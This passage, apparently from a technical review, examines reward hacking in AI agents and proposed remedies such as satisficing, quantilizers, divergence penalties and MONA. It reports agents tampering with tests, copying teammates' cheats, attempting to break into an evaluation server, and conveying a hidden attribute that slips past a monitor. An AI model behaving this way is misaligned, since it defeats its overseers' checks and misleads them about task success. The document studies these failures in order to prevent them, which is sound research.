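| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

Jiang and Tang argue that stronger reasoning makes the problem worse, because capable models construct better excuses, while weaker ones mostly forget the constraints. The two strongest models did show the largest falls, but even under high pressure they met more constraints than the other three did under low pressure. GPT-4o's fall was 18.0 points when it was asked to criticise its own plan and 16.6 when it was not, a difference too small to show that reflection does harm.

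Roth and colleagues found more gaming on harder games, which agrees with Jiang and Tang's finding about pressure. Roth and colleagues also told models that they would be punished or replaced if they lost. This had little effect on gaming, and two models gamed less, which seems to contradict the finding. However, these threats did not make the games harder to win, whereas Jiang and Tang set goals that conflicted with the rules. The results on harder games are therefore a closer comparison.

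Whether a model knows it is departing from people's expectations does not show which of these causes is responsible. Jiang and Tang describe reward hacking as a blind process in which the model does not realise this, but o3's answers to METR suggest otherwise. Changing one condition at a time is a more useful test. If closing a loophole ends the behaviour, the score was at fault. If a clearer description of the task ends it, the agent had probably misunderstood. If it stops when the agent has more time or a permitted way to finish, pressure is the likely cause.

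The causes can also combine. Training that rewards finished tasks and ignores broken rules uses a flawed score, and it may produce an agent that later breaks rules under pressure, even when its instructions are complete. In one evaluation that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model tried to break into the evaluation system from an outside server.

Users seem to complain more about agents that overstep than about agents that game a score. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents from public posts. An automatic classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 6.0% as reward hacking and 1.2% as test tampering. Nobody has verified these reports, and people may not notice when an agent games a test.

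### How well a score-maximising planner describes these agents

The description fits best when ordinary software does the maximising. In *SpecBench*, one search program repeatedly picks the most promising version so far and prompts the coding agent to fix or improve it. The whole system then searches for a high visible score, regardless of what the language model inside it does.

There is also evidence that training can push the model itself in this direction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave models contrasting beliefs about what a grader rewards and tested whether their behaviour followed. Apollo Research, which ran the study with OpenAI, reports that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as training goes on. The resulting models may act against their developers' intentions when they believe this earns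 more reward.

Other results fit the description less well. A planner that only maximized its score would use any shortcut it predicted would raise that score, but Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding shortcuts reduced their use in all five models. AISI found that models often cheated without first mentioning it in their written reasoning. The models may have compared their options without writing this down, but the text gives no evidence of it.

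*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that language-model agents are not pure score-maximisers. It reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, built from six leading models, that could see their teammates' submissions. Nearly every agent copied a teammate's cheat when it was labelled "accepted", as a score-maximiser would. But most also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", although the label suggested that it would fail.

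Seeing a cheat also affected later work. On a new problem with no submissions to copy, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The agents may have been imitating the cheat, or they may have learned what the graders would accept. Imitation is the more natural explanation for copying rejected cheats, though some agents may have copied them in case a second attempt would pass.

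Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as it is, so a high rate of gaming does not show which motivation a model has. The difference affects the remedy, because repairing a score removes the benefit of a cheat, but agents that imitate one another may keep copying the cheat anyway. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

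## Satisficing and aspiration levels

A satisficing agent can stop searching once it finds an option that is good enough, while an agent that gains from every extra point of score always has a reason to look for another shortcut. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, who wanted to explain how people and animals choose with limited knowledge and computing power.

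### Simon's proposal

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that economic theory assumed people had a complete list of options, a probability for every outcome and a single scale of value. In his alternative, people only judge whether an outcome is satisfactory. Someone selling a house might consider $15,000 acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much, without forecasting later offers.

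The seller's $15,000 is an aspiration level. Simon suggested that this level rises when people easily find satisfactory options and falls when they don't. After a month of low offers, for example, the seller might settle for $14,000. Lowering the level makes the search more likely to end.

Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), where he imagined an animal that wanders at random until it sees food. Suppose one place in 10,000 has food, the animal sees 1,000 new places with every move, and it can make 100 moves before it starves. It will then fail only about once in 22,000 searches, although it has no utility function and compares no plans. If food were ten times rarer, it would fail 37% of the time, so whether such a simple rule is good enough depends on the environment.

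People now use "satisficing" for several different ideas. It can mean a rule for stopping a search, as in the house sale. Some philosophers treat it as a standard of rational choice, on which a good-enough option is rational even if the agent knows of a better one. It can also describe a goal, such as "deliver at least 40 parcels", that gives no credit for a 41st. An agent can satisfice in one of these senses but not another. For instance, it could search exhaustively for the surest way to deliver 40 parcels.

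### Satisficing and the cost of search

A common reply to Simon is that a satisficing agent simply maximises after subtracting the cost of searching. This is easy to check when the agent knows what offers to expect. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each costs 0.02 to see. If the seller already has an offer worth a, seeing one more brings an average gain of (1 − a)²/2. The best threshold is the one at which this gain equals the cost:

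(1 − a)²/2 = 0.02, so a = 0.8.

| Threshold | Average number of offers seen | Average offer accepted | Average result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

A satisficing seller with a threshold of 0.8 behaves exactly like a maximising seller, so the reply is correct here. But calculating that threshold requires knowing the range of offers. If offers actually fall between 0 and 0.5, a seller who insists on 0.8 will search forever. The best threshold would then be about 0.36, but a seller in an unfamiliar market cannot work that out in advance.

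Simon's adjustment still works in this case. Suppose the seller starts with a threshold of 0.8 and lowers it by 0.1 after each offer it refuses. The average result is 0.74 if offers go up to 1 and 0.24 if they go up to 0.5. Both are below the best possible results of 0.80 and 0.36, but the seller always sells and doesn't need to know which market it is in.

A defender of maximising could assign a probability to each possible market and calculate the best way to lower the threshold. That works if someone can list the possible markets and has time for the calculation. When nobody can, as with Pollock's rover on unknown ground, the defender can say only that some threshold would have been best in hindsight.

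Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study an agent that has to learn which options are good enough by trying them repeatedly. It always picks the option with the highest value of

(share of past trials) × (average reward − aspiration level).

Suppose the agent has tried option A 80 times, with an average reward of 0.5, and option B 20 times, with an average of 0.4. If the aspiration level is 0.45, A scores 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and B scores 0.2 × (−0.05) = −0.01, so the agent stays with A. If the level is 0.6, A scores −0.08 and B scores −0.04, so the agent explores B. The agent therefore explores until an option's average reward meets the aspiration level.

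If no option can reach the aspiration level, the agent never stops exploring. In simulations by Shinriki and colleagues, adjusting the level to fit the evidence reduced the agent's losses compared with always choosing the best option. An earlier proof guarantees that these losses stay finite if the level is midway between the average rewards of the two best options, but setting it there requires knowing the rewards the agent is trying to learn.

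A designer might infer an agent's aspiration level from people's behaviour. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) does this for agents that learn from demonstrations, assuming that people often demonstrate acceptable behaviour rather than their best. For example, a novice may be satisfied with a slow, jerky landing of a simulated spacecraft.

### Several goals without a common scale

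Simon noted that people often pursue goals that they can't measure on one scale, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. In 1962, the economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten proposed aspiration adaptation theory for such cases. As *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* describes it, the agent has a separate aspiration level for each goal and changes these levels in fixed steps. An urgency order determines which level it tries to raise first. When no option meets every level, the agent lowers the level of one goal, called the "retreat variable".

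Suppose a delivery company wants 95% of its parcels to arrive intact and 90% to arrive on time. If a plan can meet both levels with room to spare, the company first raises the level for intact parcels, the more urgent goal, to 96%. If no plan can meet both, it lowers the level for punctuality, the retreat variable, to 85% and searches again. It never has to decide how many late parcels are as bad as one broken parcel. However, the final plan can depend on the starting levels.

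*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* builds Selten's procedure into a small language model that approves or rejects actions by other software. It adds minimum levels that the model may never lower, so the model must refuse every option if none meets all the minimums. The comparison model was the same size and was given the priorities and minimums in its prompt. The Selten-based model did better on one set of 352 security tests (83% against 78%) and worse on another set of 200 (82% against 86%).

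The model using Selten's procedure had its clearest advantage when priorities changed between otherwise identical cases. It handled 47 of 48 such pairs correctly in the first set, compared with 35 for the other model, but only 15 of 30 in the second set. It also refused all 80 requests in which every option was unacceptable. However, a simpler model with an added option to refuse did the same without Selten's procedure, and it wrongly refused safe options less often (12.5% of cases against 29%).

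### Knowingly choosing less than the best

Simon's seller takes a good-enough offer because better ones are hard to find. In *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984), the philosopher Michael Slote went further and argued that an agent can rationally turn down a better option even when it is just as easy to get. One of his examples is a person who would enjoy a snack but declines it because they are content without it.

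Philip Pettit replied in the same year that such a choice is irrational. Suppose a seller has two cash bids on identical terms and takes the lower one because it is enough. Whatever makes the lower bid attractive makes the higher one more attractive, so the seller has no reason to prefer the lower. If the seller wants a young family to have the house, the family's lower bid is better by the seller's own values, so accepting it is not settling for less.

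Michael Byron's *Satisficing and Optimality* (1998) distinguishes satisficing as a procedure from satisficing as a standard of rationality. A person may sensibly take the first decent hotel room because they would rather spend the evening on something else. But this justification appeals to what is best for the person overall, so it doesn't support the claim that rationality requires only a good enough outcome.

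Pettit's argument is convincing for the two cash bids, but it requires one option to be better by the agent's own values. If one delivery plan breaks fewer parcels and another delivers more on time, neither may be better overall. The argument also requires the agent to know which option is better. A planning agent may know only that one plan has a higher score. If the score is an unreliable proxy, an agent that chooses the lower-scoring plan is not knowingly choosing a worse one.

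### Why a modest target may not protect against a bad proxy

An agent with a lower aspiration level accepts plans with lower scores, but it can still accept an extreme plan. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 plans. One is harmful but scores 100 because of a flaw in the measure, and 200 ordinary plans score at least 60. If the agent checks plans in random order and accepts the first that reaches 60, it has a 1 in 201 chance of choosing the harmful one. If only four of the ordinary plans reach 90, raising the level to 90 increases that chance to 1 in 5. An agent that checks the most promising plans first may choose the harmful plan at either level.

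*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that a satisficing agent able to rewrite itself may be as dangerous as a maximiser. The agent accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. Turning itself into a maximiser is an easy way to reach that level, because its expected utility will generally be at least as high as before.

A commenter on the post gives an example in which only a maximiser can succeed. Sally wants an expected total of 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the show offers her 9, and if she refuses them she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would wait for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She therefore meets her target only if she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

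Other commenters point out that Sally doesn't need to rewrite herself if she chooses a whole strategy in advance, since "refuse the 9" is already one of her options. An agent that can reach its aspiration level without changing also has no reason to prefer becoming a maximiser. Armstrong's argument therefore doesn't prove that every satisficer will become a maximiser. It does show that the goal is incomplete, because "at least 9" permits maximising and doesn't specify how to choose among the plans that qualify.

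A designer could try to close this gap by having the agent maximise its chance of making at least nine paperclips. This agent gains nothing from a tenth paperclip, but it is a maximiser again. If one machine has a 90% chance of producing the nine, a second independent machine raises the chance to 99% and a third to 99.9%. The agent can always gain a little more by adding machines, guarding them and recounting the paperclips, so a modest target doesn't guarantee that it will limit its effort.

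### Passing a target from step to step

In *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, Dumas (2023) instead gives the agent an expected total to match. An agent that should harvest 10 apples on average would miss this target if it harvested as many as possible. The difficulty is that the agent needs a new target after each step.

An agent that subtracts what it has already collected from its target can miss that target on average. In a version of Dumas's example, the agent aims for an average total of 10, and its first action brings either 15 or 1, with equal probability. After 15 it can collect nothing more, and after 1 it can collect another 9 or nothing. If it subtracts, it needs −5 more after 15, which is impossible, and 9 more after 1. Its totals are then 15 and 10, which average 12.5 instead of 10.

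The solution is to work out the lowest and highest expected totals before acting and keep the target at the same relative position between them. Here the lowest is (15 + 1)/2 = 8 and the highest is (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5, so the target's position is

(10 − 8)/(12.5 − 8) = 4/9.

If the first action brings 1, the agent can still collect between 0 and 9, so its new target is 4/9 × 9 = 4. It reaches this on average by taking the 9 with probability 4/9. Its average total is 5 in this case and 15 in the other, which gives the required 10 overall.

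*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several measures at once. The user specifies a range of acceptable expected totals, such as ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. The user can also set limits on probabilities, such as at least a 90% chance that a parcel arrives on time and at most a 2% chance that it breaks.

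At each step, the agent can propose almost any action and then choose randomly between it and others so that the expected total meets its target. Suppose the target is 6, and the action the agent prefers on safety grounds leads to 8. If another action leads to 3, the agent can choose the preferred one 60% of the time, because 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. The method gives the preferred action as much probability as the target allows.

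Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets any feasible target in expectation if it has a correct model of a finite environment in which no state can recur. The planner still has to calculate some extreme policies to find out which targets are feasible. With a single measure, these include the policy that maximises the measure, although the agent doesn't have to follow it.

### Choosing among acceptable actions

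An agent that must average 10 would usually miss its target if it became a maximiser, which answers Armstrong's argument. But the agent could also average 10 by running a dangerous plan worth 100 one time in ten and doing nothing otherwise. This meets the target just as well as a plan that always gives 10.

Dima and colleagues therefore suggest further criteria for choosing among acceptable actions. One is to prefer totals that vary little, which would count against the dangerous plan, with a variance of 900 compared with 0 for the steady plan. Another is to stay close to a default policy, such as one learned from people doing similar tasks.

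They also propose avoiding states with a high disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future, whether through malfunction or on purpose. If the agent has one move left and can bring about any of n outcomes, this potential is ln n. A robot whose key opens two rooms would score about 0.7, and one with a master key to eight rooms about 2.1, so a robot that needs to enter only one room should avoid picking up the master key.

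Minimising any of these criteria as far as possible would be another form of maximising. Dima and colleagues recommend combining them into a penalty and choosing actions at random, with probabilities proportional to e<sup>−β × penalty</sup>. A higher β makes the agent more selective. They report no experiments on whether the criteria prevent harm, and a criterion such as disordering potential is itself a proxy for safety.

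### Tests of satisficing reinforcement learning

Dumas tested agents that learned their estimates by trial and error, with rewards scaled so that the best policy earned 1. In the simplest version, the agent aims a fixed fraction of the way from the lowest value to the highest at every step. This worked predictably when the agent repeatedly chose between slot machines, but it is less predictable when early actions affect later options. In one two-step example with a maximum of 20, aiming halfway at both steps gives an average of 5 instead of 10, because the agent reaches the second step only half the time and then collects half of the reward available there.

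Keeping the target at the same relative position should fix this, but in the experiments it was less stable than simple subtraction. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (2023), a post about the same project, explains why hitting a target is harder than maximising. A maximiser can act correctly even if all its estimates are too low, as long as the best action still has the highest estimate, but an agent that must hit a target needs accurate estimates of how much each action is worth.

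A later version learned the lower and upper limits separately. After 100,000 training steps, it still underestimated the values, but after a million steps it did about as well as simple subtraction on the slot machines and a boat race. It did poorly at crossing an empty room to reach a goal.

In the boat race, language models learned to step back and forth over one tile. Dumas measured how closely the agent's observed reward matched its target, not whether it completed laps, so the experiments don't test whether a modest target protects against a bad proxy.

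### Thresholds for language models

Developers can combine a language model's helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities into one score, or set a standard for each. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a large collection of requirements, each with a maximum acceptable loss. Training aims to minimise the chance that the model violates a randomly chosen requirement, and gives no credit for reducing a loss further below its maximum.

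To illustrate the benefit, suppose a self-driving car has limits of 0.20 for errors in imitating human drivers and 0.05 for collisions with rare hazards.

| | Imitation loss | Hazard loss | Average | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1 of 2 |
| Model B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.115 | 2 of 2 |

The average favours model A, because its better imitation makes up for its collisions. With thresholds, model B wins.

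Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate how much testing such a model needs. Suppose it violates more than 5% of the requirements by a margin of over 0.1, with losses measured from 0 to 1. By their formula, testing it on 120 randomly chosen requirements, with 35 new examples for each, has at least a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. The test can't detect a problem that none of the possible requirements covers.

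*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds while a model writes its answer. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one quality, such as helpfulness, while keeping the expected scores for others above set levels. It also penalises KL divergence from the original model. At each step, it multiplies the probability of a possible next token by

e<sup>(helpfulness + λ × harmlessness)/β</sup>,

where both qualities are estimated scores for the finished answer and β is the weight on the KL penalty. The weight λ is zero if the answer is already expected to be harmless enough, and it increases when the threshold requires more attention to harmlessness.

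The researchers chose a threshold by generating answers with a 7-billion-parameter model and asking GPT-4 which were harmless. Harmlessness scores ranged from −36 to 0, and over 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 were harmless, so the researchers concluded that higher scores were unnecessary. SITAlign improved the win-or-tie rate on helpfulness by 22.3% compared with a method that maximised a weighted sum, while meeting the harmlessness threshold. The weighted-sum method did better on harmlessness, so preferring SITAlign depends on accepting that the threshold was high enough.

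The threshold also applies to the expected score rather than to each answer. If half the possible answers scored 0 and half scored −24, their average would meet a threshold of −12, although many of the low-scoring answers could be harmful. SITAlign still maximises a helpfulness score, so errors in that score can lead it to choose worse answers. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces the over-optimisation of learned rewards. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a similar design in training, maximising one objective while setting minimum levels for the rest.

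A threshold can also be the best choice for a designer who wants to maximise. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, consider a model trained with a KL penalty and a reward that must lie between 0 and B. They prove that the user does best when the reward is B for every answer above a certain quality and 0 for every answer below it.

In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the designer uses those values as rewards, the model gives the neutral answer 23% of the time and the user's average value is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3, it gives the neutral answer 69% of the time and the average is 1.69. The best threshold equals this average, just as the house seller's threshold of 0.8 equalled the average result after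 search costs.

This proof assumes that the learned score correctly measures what the user values. Even if it doesn't, the cap limits the damage. With a maximum reward of 3 and the KL penalty in the example, no answer can become more than e<sup>3</sup>, or about 20, times as likely as before. A harmful answer that the original model gives once in a million times would appear at most about once in 50,000. If a flawed, uncapped score gave that answer a reward of 20 and all others 0, the model would give it more than 99% of the time.

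## Quantilizers and other limits on optimisation

An agent with a modest target can still meet it with a bizarre plan, because the target limits only the score. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits how far its choices can depart from ordinary behaviour. It picks at random from the top fraction q of a base policy's actions, ranked by the proxy. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, suggests building the base policy from the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.

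Suppose human couriers cross the cobbled yard on one trip in 100. A delivery robot that maximises speed crosses it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1, using the couriers' behaviour as its baseline, crosses it on at most one trip in ten. If the couriers never crossed the yard, the quantilizer wouldn't either.

### Why the hidden cost stays bounded

Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a. The quantilizer sorts the actions by proxy score and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q. It drops the rest and divides the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1. If an action straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

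Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now suppose each action has a cost c(a) that the proxy omits, and that no cost is negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over the actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base policy. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are costly, and the bound holds even if those actions score highest on the proxy.

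For example, suppose the base policy takes a certain action once in 10,000 choices. The action causes 1,000 units of hidden harm, and no other action causes any. The base policy's expected harm per choice is 0.1. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes the action at most once in 100 choices, so its expected harm is at most 10. A maximiser that ranks the action highest takes it every time, so its expected harm is 1,000.

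A smaller q raises the score but weakens the bound. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one point of score offsets one point of harm.

| q | Average score | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 | −7.33 |

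The best q here is about 0.2. Finding it requires estimating the base policy's hidden cost, which is hard if disasters are rare.

Taylor also proved that no other rule offers a better trade-off between average score and the risk of hidden harm. If a rule makes some action 100 times as likely as before, all the hidden harm might come from that action, and the expected harm would then rise 100-fold. Among rules that never exceed a factor of 100, the quantilizer gets the highest average score because it gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

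Best-of-N selection has a similar limit, since drawing 100 candidates makes any action at most 100 times as likely to be selected as under the base policy. But drawing more candidates raises the limit for best-of-N and not for a quantilizer. A quantilizer that draws 10,000 candidates and picks at random from the top 100 still has a limit of 100, whereas an agent that picks the best of the 10,000 has a limit of 10,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-N can only return outputs the base policy could have produced, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the base policy produces it and on the number of draws.

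### Quantilizing one step at a time

The bound is much weaker when an agent quantilizes each step of a long task separately. Each step can make an action up to 1/q times as likely, so a sequence of T steps can become up to (1/q)<sup>T</sup> times as likely. Even with q = 0.5, ten steps give a factor of 1,024.

Suppose a disaster that costs 1,000 requires two unusual moves in a row, such as switching off an alarm and then opening a valve. People make each move once in 100 opportunities, so they make both once in 10,000. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.01 at each step could make both moves every time, giving it an expected cost of 1,000, the same as the maximiser's.

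This multiplication matters only when the cost depends on a combination of steps. If each step's cost doesn't depend on earlier steps, the total is at most 1/q times the base policy's total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an independence assumption of this kind to extend quantilization to tasks with many steps, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

Alternatively, the agent can rank complete plans and quantilize once. This restores the original bound but leaves little room for improvement at each step. An agent that spread q = 0.01 evenly over ten steps could discard only the worst 37% of actions at each step. With 100 steps, it could discard only the worst 4.5% at each.

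### When imitation or maximising is safer

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) worked out when quantilizing gives the best guarantee. He split the true objective into the proxy score and a hidden part. He assumed that the hidden part averages at least −k in people's demonstrations, on the grounds that a teacher who forgets to mention something important will usually still do it. The best strategy then depends on how large the hidden effects can be.

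| Possible hidden effects | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm only | Quantilizing, with a suitable q | Quantilizer's average score − k/q |
| Harm up to c, unlimited benefit | Maximising or imitating | Highest score − c, or demonstrators' average score − k |
| Unlimited harm and benefit | Imitating | Demonstrators' average score − k |

Hidden benefits are a problem because a quantilizer can stop taking the actions that provide them. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden cost of 1,000. The demonstrations look safe because the average is zero. But if the proxy slightly favours the harmful half, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always chooses from that half and loses 1,000. The same argument works for any number in place of 1,000, so an average hidden cost of zero doesn't guarantee any limit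 on the quantilizer's loss.

*When to use quantilization*, a post that uses the same framework, places fully general, autonomous agents in the last row of the table because their actions can have very large consequences of both kinds. It describes quantilizing as more promising for limited tasks where a modest improvement on human performance is enough. Even then, imitation is better unless the proxy score rises steeply enough to make up for the added risk.

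Carey tested the idea in three games with deliberately flawed proxies.

| Game | Proxy | What the maximiser did | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | 901 |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

The quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. They earned more true reward than the maximiser in all three games, but only one, with q = 0.01 in Hopper, clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore stronger than the results justify.

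The theory had predicted the best result in Video Pinball, the only game where the hidden effects were purely harmful. This didn't happen, possibly because the network had too little data to learn from. The top 1% of demonstrations is about 38 runs in Hopper but only four games in Video Pinball.

### Penalties for leaving the base policy

Developers of language models more often use a penalty than a strict limit. In KL regularisation, the agent maximises

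average score − β × (KL divergence from the base policy).

The best policy multiplies each action's base probability by e<sup>score/β</sup> and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A larger β keeps the agent closer to its ordinary behaviour.

Unlike a quantilizer, this policy distinguishes between the best actions and those that barely reach the top fraction. However, a large enough error in the score can overcome the penalty. In the earlier example of a harmful answer that the original model gives one time in a million, a mistaken score of 20 raised its probability above 99%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would give that answer at most one time in 10,000, however high its score.

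Calculating the best KL-regularised policy exactly is impractical for a language model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) approximates it with best-of-N selection, where the number of candidates, N, follows a Poisson distribution. A designer can then adjust the strength of the search by changing the average N, without retraining the model.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a different penalty in *Correlated Proxies*. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Elsewhere, the two may differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy.

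Their theorem limits how much harm this can do. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. The bound closely resembles the one behind Bakshi and Bose's chi-squared stopping rule. Suppose the proxy gain is 1.5 and χ² is 4. If r is 0.8, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.375. If r is 0.6, the penalty term rises to 1.6, which exceeds the proxy gain, so the theorem no longer guarantees a true gain.

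Developers usually apply the KL penalty to the choice of action in each state. This can miss small deviations that add up over many steps, a problem that also weakens step-by-step quantilizing. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy saved money by giving slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Each dose looked ordinary, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in how often the two policies visit each state would count those unhealthy states directly.

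Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in several environments. The true reward in their insulin task is the patient's health, and the proxy rewards low spending.

| Task (higher is better) | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
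| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The chi-squared penalty achieved about 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward on the traffic task and 86% on the insulin task, but only 11% on the pandemic task. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength. For a chatbot that gives one reply, penalising visits is the same as penalising actions. In that setting, chi-squared and KL divergence gave similar results (16.94 and 16.81, against 16.37 for the base policy).

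Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained agents against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their bound on the true gain is

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

In the example with r = 0.8, this guarantees a gain of 0.41 instead of 0.375. This guarantee is never lower than the earlier bound, because it gives the exact worst case.

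Liu and colleagues trained their agents for good worst-case returns, so it is unsurprising that those returns were better than with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. In a broader and more informative test, they sampled 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlations. Their main method had a higher average return and less variation across a wide range of correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks.

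They also found a practical weakness in the earlier method. It uses a second neural network to estimate how unusual each situation is, and that network had been trained too little, so the agent still entered situations that the base policy never reached. More training reduced this problem. There is still no principled way to choose r when the true reward is unknown.

### Limiting how far ahead an agent optimises

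A designer can also limit the agent's horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied cheating that takes several steps, such as tampering with a test and then passing it. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains each action on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, but not on the rewards from later steps. Tampering with the test therefore gains the agent nothing unless the overseer approves of the tampering itself.

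In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. The evaluator checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

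In another experiment, a model summarised each loan application without mentioning nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to approve it. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances less favourably for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality.

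The approval has to come from the overseer's prediction, not the actual outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues instead scored each summary by letting a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, the model again learned to convey nationality. MONA also cannot stop cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers.

A drawback of the shorter horizon is that an agent may not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose plans people may not understand. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, because they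 expected people to detect and fix those systems' mistakes.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines a small game from the original MONA study, in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the original data, agents cheated in 91.5% of runs after ordinary training. With MONA and perfect approval, they never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned model. The best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time after training for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely completes the task also has few chances to cheat, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

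### How much choice a quantilizer has

A quantilizer is roughly as powerful as a perfect optimiser that can choose only log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) bits of its plan. If a fixed list of 1/q plans is drawn at random from the base policy, the best plan on the list will usually be near the top fraction q, and naming it takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) bits. This is about 7 bits for q = 0.01 and 20 bits for q = one in a million. Someone who thinks a superintelligent optimiser would be dangerous even with 20 bits of output might therefore also distrust a quantilizer with that q.

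Bits are a good measure of how hard a quantilizer optimises, but the danger depends on the base policy it samples from. If the base policy picks computer programs at random, 20 bits of optimisation may be enough to select a short program that builds something dangerous. If it picks routes as a courier would, 20 bits only select an unusually fast route that a courier might take.

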